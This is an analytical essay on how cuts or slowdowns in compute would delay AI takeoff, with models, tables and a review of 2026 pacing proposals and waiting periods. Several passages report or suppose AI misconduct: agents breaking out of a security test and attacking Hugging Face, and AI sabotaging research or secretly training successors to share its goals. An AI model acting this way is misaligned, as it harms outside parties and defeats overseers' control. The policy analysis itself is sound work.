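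This supports the power law fairly well, but the evidence comes from only two model families. Most time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and Llama's were measured with less care than METR normally takes. Both families date from 2024, before reinforcement learning produced most of the gains in reasoning, so a slope based on them may not apply to newer models.

More importantly, the test covers only the step from effective compute to time horizon. It doesn't show that more experimental compute causes methods to improve, or that fewer experiments would slow their improvement. That half of the model rests on the economics of ideas and on the historical growth of compute and methods together. Many other things grew at the same time, including the number of AI researchers.

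### What slower growth would do to the dates

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute keeps growing at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate and that chips would keep getting cheaper as before.

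If computing power grew more slowly, AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

The reason is that AI reaches high reliability later, when compute is already growing slowly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Closing that gap takes more than three doublings, or about two years at seven months per doubling and four years at 14 months. The gap was unusually large for that model. For Claude Mythos Preview, it was only two to two and a half doublings.

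The delays could be longer still if the flattening for the largest Llama and Qwen models was real, because each further doubling of the time horizon would then take more effective compute than the last. In a forecast that allows for this, one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two. Two model families are too little evidence to choose between those numbers, but if returns to compute diminish at all, the main forecast understates the delay.

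### If compute stops growing altogether

With a fixed amount of compute, researchers can still run experiments and improve their methods. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the number of experiments no longer grows to make up for it. The equation for A then implies that methods never stop improving, but improve more and more slowly.

How slowly methods improve depends on β. The table starts from Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that methods have been improving 3.5-fold a year, and uses two illustrative values of β. If β is 1, methods gain the same absolute amount each year, so their percentage growth falls quickly.

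| Doublings of the time horizon | Compute grows as before | Compute growth halves | Compute flat, β = 0.5 | Compute flat, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 14 months | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 | 14 months | 28 months | 5.8 years | 16 years |
| 3 | 21 months | 42 months | 14 years | 77 years |
| 4 | 28 months | 56 months | 32 years | 357 years |

The last number is not a literal prediction, but the pattern is important. A freeze causes little delay if AI is one doubling from the milestone, but decades of delay if it is four doublings away. The four-doubling delay is much longer than the one in the first section's example, where methods kept improving at a constant rate after compute stopped growing.

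Hiring more researchers would help offset slower growth in compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues model the search for new methods as depending on both staff and compute, with staff given about two thirds of the weight. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute stayed flat, methods would improve by about 35% a year and the time horizon would double roughly every five years. But a lab cannot keep adding 60% more staff every year for long, especially in a slump.

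### What happened in 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced its outgrown tests and published results from its latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

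That is well ahead of the model's forecast. Even without a slowdown, the forecast was that AI would reach one-month tasks in 2029. If its time horizon doubled every seven months, that would put one-week tasks in late 2027 or 2028, but AI reached them in 2026. One-month tasks are only about two doublings away. They would arrive in mid-2027 at the current pace, and in the first half of 2029 even if each doubling took 14 months from now on. The 2033 date is therefore probably obsolete.

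Faster growth in compute explains only part of this. OpenAI's compute spending has recently tripled each year, compared with 2.1-fold annual growth between 2017 and 2024. If a dollar also buys 35% more computing each year, OpenAI's compute now grows about 1.3 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. By the proportional rule, the time horizon should then double about every five months, rather than every 3.6 months.

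Anthropic fits the rule even less well. If its training runs have stopped growing and only its experimental compute has grown, the equations predict progress at about half the former speed. METR found progress at about twice the former speed, although it used a different measure of capability.

Researchers disagree about the cause. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing part of the research. The futurist Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. A simpler explanation for the whole trend may be that reinforcement learning works best on tasks a computer can check automatically, and METR measures its time horizon mostly on such tasks.

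The same models do much worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Naam calculates from company data that AI completes real tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks take people no more than about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 30 to 40 times as long.

But AI has also been getting better at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. A rough fit to these figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest trend but faster than its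 old trend of doubling every seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% reliability between June and October. AI might therefore reach a one-month time horizon on METR's tasks years before it can do a month of a researcher's job, which usually also involves working with other people.

### AI that does its own research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded a software-only singularity from their model. Their main equation has no term for research labour, so adding a million AI researchers would make no difference without more chips. They say the model holds only until such a singularity begins.

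This leaves out the possibility that AI does the research, which their version with staff can include. Suppose better methods let the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. Multiplying labour's weight, 0.67, by the 0.95 for λ/β gives 0.64. This product plays the same role as *r* in the previous section, and because it is below 1, progress on fixed chips still slows down, but far less. With β at 1, and if the AI researchers begin by contributing as much as the people they replace, the time horizon's fourth doubling comes after about 18 years instead of 357. With somewhat more favourable numbers, the product would exceed 1 and progress would speed up without any new chips.

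Naam thinks the real loop is weaker than that. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger for the loop to sustain itself. If so, slower compute growth would still cause long delays, though shorter ones than in a model without AI researchers.

Others expect the runaway within about a year. Kokotajlo wrote in November that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute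 or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, though METR's researchers had changed their minds several times and were not confident. If these forecasts are right, a slowdown in compute growth in 2028 or later would come too late to delay the automation of research, but it could still lengthen the rest of takeoff.

### An investment slump

A slump would slow growth more abruptly than longer lead times would. Suppose investors refuse to pay for any increase in compute for two years, and then growth resumes at the old rate. By the equations behind the table, a lab would make about half a year's worth of progress in those two years, all of it from better methods, leaving it about a year and a half behind. It would then lose most of the remaining six months, because its methods would have improved during the slump while its compute stayed flat, and they would improve more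 slowly than usual until compute caught up.

The effect could be milder than this in the first year, because a fall in spending doesn't destroy chips and companies would probably finish most of the data centres already under construction. Chip rental prices would fall, so a lab with a smaller budget could keep much of its compute. If customers also bought less AI, labs could move the spare chips to research. A short slump might ruin OpenAI, which depends on new funding, but barely delay the first transformative AI, because profitable companies such as Google and Microsoft could keep investing.

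The slowdown could be worse in later years, because investors would also stop paying for chip factories. A new factory takes four to five years to build, so one that a manufacturer cancels in 2028 would be missing in 2032 or 2033, perhaps long after investors had regained confidence. A two-year slump could therefore delay distant milestones by more than two years.

An investment slump is also most likely if revenue has stopped growing and transformative AI still looks ten years away, since investors would have little reason to withdraw if AI were about to automate research. The slump could then cause a delay of several years, but transformative AI would have arrived late even without it.

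## A tenfold cut in research compute

In a slump, a lab can't buy many new chips, but it keeps the ones it has. A government could slow research much more by taking most of those chips out of research, for example with a compute floor that reserved them for customers. In a 2026 estimate made with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold cut in research compute would slow takeoff about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5-fold to eightfold.

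An 18-month takeoff would then last about nine years. Chinese labs have a small fraction of American labs' compute but are only months behind, which looks hard to reconcile with this estimate. They keep up partly because they can copy American labs and partly because their compute keeps growing, whereas the estimate assumes that compute falls tenfold and then stays there.

### Why the answer is neither ten nor two

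The estimate assumes that experiments, AI researchers and the training of new models all lose the same share of their compute.

Most models of takeoff calculate an AI's capability by multiplying all the compute that has gone into training by the current efficiency of the lab's methods. This works well enough while compute grows smoothly, but both ways of representing a sudden cut give wrong answers.

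Modeling a tenfold cut by dividing a lab's training compute so far by ten overstates the slowdown. This method assumes that the lab's best AI loses nine tenths of its effective compute overnight, but the lab still has the model it trained before the cut. It can improve that model with more reinforcement learning and use it to speed up the remaining research.

The other way is to leave the past total alone and add new compute at a tenth of the old rate. The total then hardly grows, but methods keep improving, and the calculation applies every improvement to all the training the lab has ever done. Since better methods account for half or more of recent progress, the cut appears to slow the lab by a factor of two or less. This understates the slowdown, because a model trained in 2025 doesn't get better when someone invents a better training method in 2027. To benefit from the new method, the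 lab has to train with it, and it has only a tenth as much compute to do so.

The modified model avoids both errors by treating AI development as one continuous training run. It weights each day's training by the efficiency of that day's methods and adds it to what the AI has already learned.

### Deriving the slowdown

Let K be the AI's capability, measured in effective compute, T the compute the lab puts into training each year, and S the efficiency of its methods. Each year's training adds T × S to K, so:

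growth rate of K = T × S ÷ K

Methods improve according to the same kind of equation that Whitfill and colleagues use:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^b

Here R is research effort, and b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. Research effort depends on compute with an elasticity of a, so a tenfold cut in compute divides R by 10^a. If a is 0.5, research effort falls by a factor of 3.2.

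On the day of the cut, T falls tenfold while S and K stay the same, so the AI improves ten times more slowly. Improvement in methods slows only 3.2-fold. Because methods now improve faster than the AI does, each new unit of training adds more relative to what the AI has already learned. The growth rate of K therefore recovers somewhat, until it equals that of S.

Now compare two labs when they reach the same capability, one with its full compute and one with a tenth. Call the slowdown N. The second lab has a tenth of the training compute but is only N times slower, so by the first equation its methods must be 10 ÷ N times as efficient. By the second equation, its methods improve more slowly for two reasons. It puts in less research effort, and it has already used up more of the easy ideas:

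N = 10^a × (10 ÷ N)^b

Solving for N gives:

N = 10^((a + b) ÷ (1 + b))

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, N is 10^0.75, or about 5.6. The poorer lab reaches each level of capability with methods about 1.8 times as efficient, which recovers part of the tenfold loss.

The result isn't affected by the AI researchers' skill, because skill depends on capability and the labs being compared have equally capable AIs. The factor should therefore be similar whether takeoff would otherwise have been fast or slow.

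| Elasticity of research effort to compute (a) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.65 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

If b is extremely large, methods barely improve whatever the lab does, so only the amount of training matters and the slowdown is the full tenfold. If b is close to zero, good ideas don't run out, and the slowdown comes only from the loss of research effort, which makes it 3.2-fold when a is 0.5. Even if researchers needed no compute to find new methods (a = 0), the lab would still be 3.2 times slower with b at 1, because it would still need compute to train its models.

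### How many years the cut adds

The delay depends on how much of takeoff remains when the cut comes. The next table uses a = 0.5 and b = 1. Its figures are for a lab that, without the cut, would improve both its methods and its AI's effective compute tenfold a year with a fixed stock of chips.

| Time left at full speed | Time left after a tenfold cut | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months | 8.6 |
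| 6 months | 3.4 years | 6.7 |
| 18 months | 9 years | 6.0 |
| 3 years | 17 years | 5.8 |

The slowdown is closest to tenfold when the lab is near finishing, because better methods have little time to make up for the lost compute. But an early cut still causes a much longer delay. In December 2025, according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland gave a 60% chance that getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than three years. In the other 40% of cases, a lasting cut at the start could add well over a decade.

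An informal calculation in the same framework estimated that military strikes would delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years if they destroyed 90% of the leading lab's present and future compute and also damaged the chip supply chain. The estimated delay falls to six months if the strikes come just before the lab would have finished. Stretching an 18-month takeoff to nine years also adds 7.5 years, but this agreement is weak evidence for the estimate because both calculations rest on the same assumptions about software.

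The nine-year figure is only approximate because it multiplies the usual 18-month forecast, which assumes that labs keep adding chips, by six. The sixfold factor compares a lab whose compute is frozen with one whose compute is cut tenfold and then frozen. Takeoff would probably take longer than 18 months with frozen compute. In the original model's median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. If a freeze alone stretched takeoff to two years, adding the cut would stretch it to about twelve years.

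A cut without a freeze would cause a much shorter delay. If research compute then grew fourfold each year, as training compute has done recently, it would return to its old level in about 20 months. The lab would then have as many chips as on the day of the cut, but better methods and a better AI, so the delay could be at most 20 months.

This also explains most of the apparent conflict with the Chinese record. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors. The institute calculates from past growth in capabilities with compute that this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese labs make up about half of it through distillation. The lead stays the same only while both sides' compute keeps growing, and it would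 widen under a freeze.

### A cut before takeoff

The slowdown factor changes little with the timing of the cut. With the model's other inputs at their median values, it ranges from 5.2 to about 6, depending on the capability level at which the cut comes. In simulations of a cut two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown is about fivefold. It is probably smaller in this case partly because human programmers still do much of the work at that stage, so research depends less on chips.

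The total delay changes far more, because an early cut slows everything that follows. If the cut came two years before the Automated Coder and stayed in place, those two years would become about ten. An 18-month takeoff would take roughly nine years, so top-expert-dominating AI would arrive after about 19 years instead of three and a half. Both periods would be even longer if compute would otherwise have grown.

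That opportunity may already be gone. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the Automated Coder were mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, so a cut two years earlier would fall in mid-2026 or mid-2028. The group's November forecasts imply that the milestone will arrive in 2027 or earlier, which would put the right time for a cut in 2025 or before.

### The inputs behind the factor

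Most of the uncertainty in the factor comes from uncertainty about the current rate of software progress. Forecasters infer b from how much research effort has grown and how quickly methods have improved. For a given growth in effort, faster improvement means that ideas were getting harder to find more slowly, so b must be lower. With a lower b, the lab with fewer chips can make up more of its loss.

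Estimates of the rate vary widely. Whitfill and colleagues put it at about 3.5-fold a year, while the work on the tenfold cut assumes perhaps tenfold. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares several methods, including one based on the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which has typically fallen 40-fold a year. Naively converting that price trend into compute gives a 1,600-fold gain each year. The paper dismisses this figure as obviously too large, since much of the price drop comes from distillation and from models that fit the benchmarks too closely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that many of the fiercest debates about AI depend on this poorly understood rate.

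The slowdown is not very sensitive to b. Suppose b is 1 if methods have been improving 3.5-fold a year. If they have instead been improving tenfold a year with the same growth in research effort, b is about 0.54, and the slowdown falls from 5.6-fold to 4.7-fold. The faster progress of 2026 doesn't necessarily imply a lower b, because AI has also been adding research effort. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, much of the extra progress came from more research effort rather than from ideas being easier to find.

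The other important input is how much research effort depends on compute for experiments. The AI Futures Project estimated this by polling AI researchers. In the original model, even with unlimited labour, doubling the compute for experiments increases research effort by at most 57%, which corresponds to an a of 0.65. A tenfold cut would then reduce research effort at most 4.5-fold.

A poll is weak evidence here because the questions concerned human researchers, for instance what they could do with ten times the compute or unlimited labour, and nobody has worked at a lab where AI does all the research. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also mentions that a lab with vast amounts of AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments. The model leaves out this shift, which would reduce *a* and therefore the slowdown.

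Research could also depend on chips more than the polled researchers think. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* includes the objection that nobody has a good estimate of how far insight can replace experiments. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, a software-only singularity would die out before methods became ten times as efficient. The original AI Futures model uses an elasticity of about 0.87, which lets labour replace compute somewhat more easily. If the manufacturing figure is closer to the truth, the slowdown from a tenfold cut is probably larger than the model suggests.

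### Simplifications that could matter

The estimate simplifies the math by assuming one continuous training run, but labs sometimes have to start again because a new architecture may not be able to use what the old model learned. A new run that takes three months with full compute would take 30 months with a tenth of it. The estimate leaves out this delay, so the real slowdown could be longer, especially if transformative AI requires a new kind of model rather than steady improvement of existing ones.

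The model also assumes that a new method is as valuable to a small lab as to a large one, but Gundlach's results and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* suggest otherwise. In a test on a small AI model, three improvements that work at any scale were together worth a 3.5-fold increase in compute. Improvements that depend on scale can be worth a 10- to 50-fold increase or more, but only to developers with enough compute to use them. After a cut, a lab may be unable to test or use some of the ideas that would have helped it most. Its existing AI model would still contain the benefits of earlier large runs, which would limit the damage at first.

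The slowdown might be smaller, however, because a lab would probably not cut all its research equally. In the model, a lab that wants the best possible AI by a fixed date should use all its chips for experiments at first and then switch them all to training. Competition makes this plan risky, since the lab would have no better AI to sell in the meantime, but moving some chips between experiments and training would still reduce the slowdown.

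It is hard to say whether these errors cancel out. Kokotajlo considered the original model the best available description of AI automating its own research, but trusted its takeoff speed less than its date for the Automated Coder. The 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 covers only uncertainty about the inputs. The equations could also be wrong, so the real range should be wider.

### A cut in one country

A cut at a single lab would hardly delay transformative AI, but a cut across all the leading American labs would delay it more, because Chinese labs have far fewer chips. If the Americans' 16-to-1 advantage also holds for research compute, a tenfold cut would still leave them with 1.6 times as much as the Chinese labs.

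Replacing 10 with 16 in the formula, and keeping a at 0.5 and b at 1, gives an eightfold slowdown. With compute frozen everywhere and nobody to copy, Chinese labs would advance at about an eighth of the speed American labs would have had without the cut, and the restricted American labs at a little over a sixth. But an American law wouldn't freeze Chinese compute. Once China's compute had doubled, its labs would have more chips for research than American ones, and the world's delay would depend on how quickly China could add more.

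## Anthropic's six-week postponement and proposed US limits on AI research

In 2026 Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make every leading lab wait before using a new model for research. The AI Futures Project's estimates of the delay from such measures range from two or three days to about a year. That is far less than the delay from a lasting tenfold cut in research compute, partly because labs could keep adding chips under these measures.

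### From an open letter to a draft law

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the AI Futures Project, they asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not say when these tools should be used to slow development down.

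In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

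Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he hoped to gain a year or two. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with China. Governments might have to exempt the companies' cooperation from some antitrust rules, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

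Dario Amodei's main competitors agreed, at least in public. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Sam Altman replied, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support, and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators in, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That autumn, OpenAI found that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The testers still couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

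President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The White House has since taken two actions, neither of which slows research. It published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends measures similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, and it has moved toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

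Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's share listing. He again rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before labs use new models for research, and the power to block models that become more capable without becoming safer.

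Anthropic also acted on its own, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January and adopting a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It moved more than 100 employees from its core capabilities teams to alignment and safety work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

### How much time each measure gains

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published estimates the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Two weeks earlier, two of his colleagues had estimated the effect of capping the compute that labs use to make models more capable, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

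| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
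| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The waiting-period figures are medians of wide distributions, and they come from the group's own model, whose forecast dates have moved by years.

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

While Anthropic postpones pretraining, its researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models with reinforcement learning and use those models to write code. The company can also use the chips intended for pretraining for other work.

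When the postponed run starts, it will have better methods and more chips than it would have had in November. In the first section's invented example, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or by a third in six weeks. A run that would have taken 90 days in November now takes 68, so the finished model arrives about 20 days late instead of 42. The lab loses less than 20 days of research, because it keeps working during that time with a somewhat weaker model than it would otherwise have had.

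The two-to-three-day delay Lifland estimates is about 6% of six weeks, so in his model the lab still makes about 94% of the progress it would have made. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. But even stopping all research for six weeks would delay the lab in the invented example by less than three weeks, because chips would keep arriving.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the postponement as "very substantial" for a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be substantial commercially if customers have to wait longer for a better product, but it has less effect on when transformative AI arrives, especially as OpenAI and Google don't have to wait for Anthropic.

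Outsiders also have no way to check the postponement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. In October, Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in the prospectus would be legally dangerous. But the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before the share listing, so the slowdown had not reached its products.

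### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, a lab may test its new model, but its researchers must keep using an older one, which limits how much AI can contribute to research.

Amodei regards the use of AI to improve AI as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as filtering data. At the other, an AI would build its successor, which would build another, without human involvement or understanding. A waiting period is meant to prevent this runaway process without restricting the routine work. If each generation of AI has to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, the cycle can repeat at most about four times a year, however capable the AI becomes, compared with 26 times if the wait is 14 days.

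In Lifland's estimates, each wait delays the Superhuman AI Researcher by roughly the length of the wait and top-expert-dominating AI by a little under twice that. This makes sense if the delays accumulate, because a lab that always works with slightly outdated AI produces its next model late, and that model then has to wait too. The effect is small while humans do most of the research and grows as AI does more of it.

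If the delay to top-expert-dominating AI is about 1.7 times the wait, as it is for waits of 60 to 90 days, gaining the year that Amodei wants would take a wait of about seven months. Amodei's draft would let a government agency lengthen the initial 60 to 90 days substantially, so the agency could reach seven months without a new law. In August the AI Futures Project suggested barring labs from using any model for research until nine months after its training ended. By the same rough ratio, this would delay top-expert-dominating AI by about 15 months.

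These are probably upper estimates. Lifland assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement to a model, while Amodei's draft covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A lab could make many individually insignificant improvements and use each one immediately. Anthropic's 14-day rule also exempts research on alignment and security. The company decides for itself which research qualifies, and better tools for understanding a model can also help make it more capable.

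### A pause and compute floors

The AI Futures Project's August proposals also include limits on research compute. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. New training would stop, but some progress would continue. Companies might produce training data in advance, and human engineers could find cheaper ways to run existing models. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

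A pause also has to come at the right time. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that nobody can predict when the critical period will come, and that pausing too early freezes AI at a stage when extra safety work isn't especially useful. An early pause might also leave less time later, when time matters more. felipecalerof therefore favours limits that a regulator can adjust, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate.

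For a longer slowdown, the AI Futures Project suggests that a company use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that some of the safety research would also improve capabilities, by about as much as another 5% of compute would, so the company would effectively have at most about 10% for capabilities.

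Labs would have an incentive to label ordinary research as safety research. The proposal would therefore require them to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A lab that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could use. Labs could also exploit the customer share if an outside company rented a lab's model, generated training data with it and sold the data back. Labs would have to agree not to buy such data or train on their customers' conversations.

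The numbers allow a rough estimate of the delay. In Larsen and Dean's example, a lab without limits uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Falling to an effective 10% is a 6.4-fold cut. The formula from the previous section, with the same middle values, turns this into a fourfold slowdown:

6.4^0.75 ≈ 4

An 18-month takeoff would then last about six years if the lab's total compute stayed fixed. But the floors are percentages, and the lab would keep buying chips. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, 10% of the new total will equal 64% of the old one after 16 months:

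log 6.4 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.34 years

As with the tenfold cut without a freeze in the previous section, the delay can't be longer than that. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 13 months for a 15% cap. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, though their model may calculate the delay differently.

The floors could even become less effective over time, because if customers paid for the extra computing, the lab would earn more and could buy chips faster. A government that wanted a delay of several years would have to keep lowering the percentage allowed for research as total computing power grew, or limit the total.

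It would also have to know how companies use their compute. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips and use AI to help classify it, while outside auditors check the totals. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing the results every two weeks. They admit that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a lab with a 15% cap could secretly use 21%, and the maximum delay would fall from 13 months to fewer than ten.

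### Which rules slow the end of takeoff

Compute floors slow each stage of takeoff by a similar factor, so they add the most time to the longest stage. This is usually an early stage, because progress speeds up as AI takes over the research. A lag on the models used for research adds a similar number of months to every stage.

The table shows the difference for an 18-month takeoff, which this example divides into 12 months before the Superhuman AI Researcher and six after it. The last row assumes that each stage is delayed by the lag's full length, as Lifland's results roughly suggest.

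| Rule | Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | Superhuman AI Researcher to top-expert-dominating AI | Whole takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Compute limit that halves the speed of research | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Nine-month lag on models used for research | 21 months | 15 months | 36 months |

Both rules double the length of takeoff, but the lag adds half of the extra time to the second stage, while the compute limit adds only a third of it there. The lag also has a much larger effect if takeoff is fast. If takeoff would otherwise last six months, halving the speed of research adds six months, while the lag still adds up to 18.

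A lag could be easier to agree on because someone who doubts that AI will ever improve itself rapidly can accept a rule they expect to slow very little. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or secretly train the next model to share its goals. The public would probably get new models before the labs' own researchers could use them, which would give everyone else more time to react. Compute limits have the advantage over a lag before takeoff begins, when AI contributes less to research but experiments already need chips.

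### Limits that depend on the danger

The measures described so far slow research whether or not it is dangerous at the time. Amodei's draft law also includes a conditional limit, which would let the government block further training or use of a model that reached a certain level of capability unless its developer showed that safety and security had improved correspondingly. No one can give a fixed delay for such a rule, because it would be zero if labs could always produce the evidence and indefinite if they never could.

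In August the AI Futures Project said a version of this would be the best system in principle. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and a company that exceeded its risk limit would have to slow down or work more safely. The group's example allows each of three companies roughly a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. The group estimates that this would reduce the total risk from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It calls the 1% limit "enormously high" compared with aviation rules.

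By December, Lifland preferred compute caps for now. Assessors don't yet have reliable ways to measure the danger, companies will press them for favourable answers, and a government could use their judgement to punish a company it disliked. A rule about percentages of compute is cruder but leaves less to dispute.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress also suggest conditional limits. They would first define a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a lab passes it, the government would give the lab incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

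They are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, because they worry that governments might regulate badly. They also think it unclear how much automated research will speed up AI. But they argue that governments can't improvise a well-designed slowdown in an emergency. Without preparation, a public backlash could lead to much cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Most of their 23 recommendations would therefore cause no delay now, but would give the government better information and develop ways to verify agreements. They want any measure to be worthwhile even if the danger never appears.

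### Whether China would take the lead

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would keep going. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, so he combines pacing with stricter controls on chip exports and on copying American models.

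Supporters of pacing reply that Chinese labs would slow down too, because they learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists riding close behind a leader, who lose some of their shelter if the leader slows down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that America's main advantage is its AI compute, which is about nine times China's. As AI takes over research, that compute becomes a larger and faster research workforce, which could help the United States speed up again if necessary. Parrack acknowledges that China might pool its chips when American companies couldn't, and that the export controls might fail.

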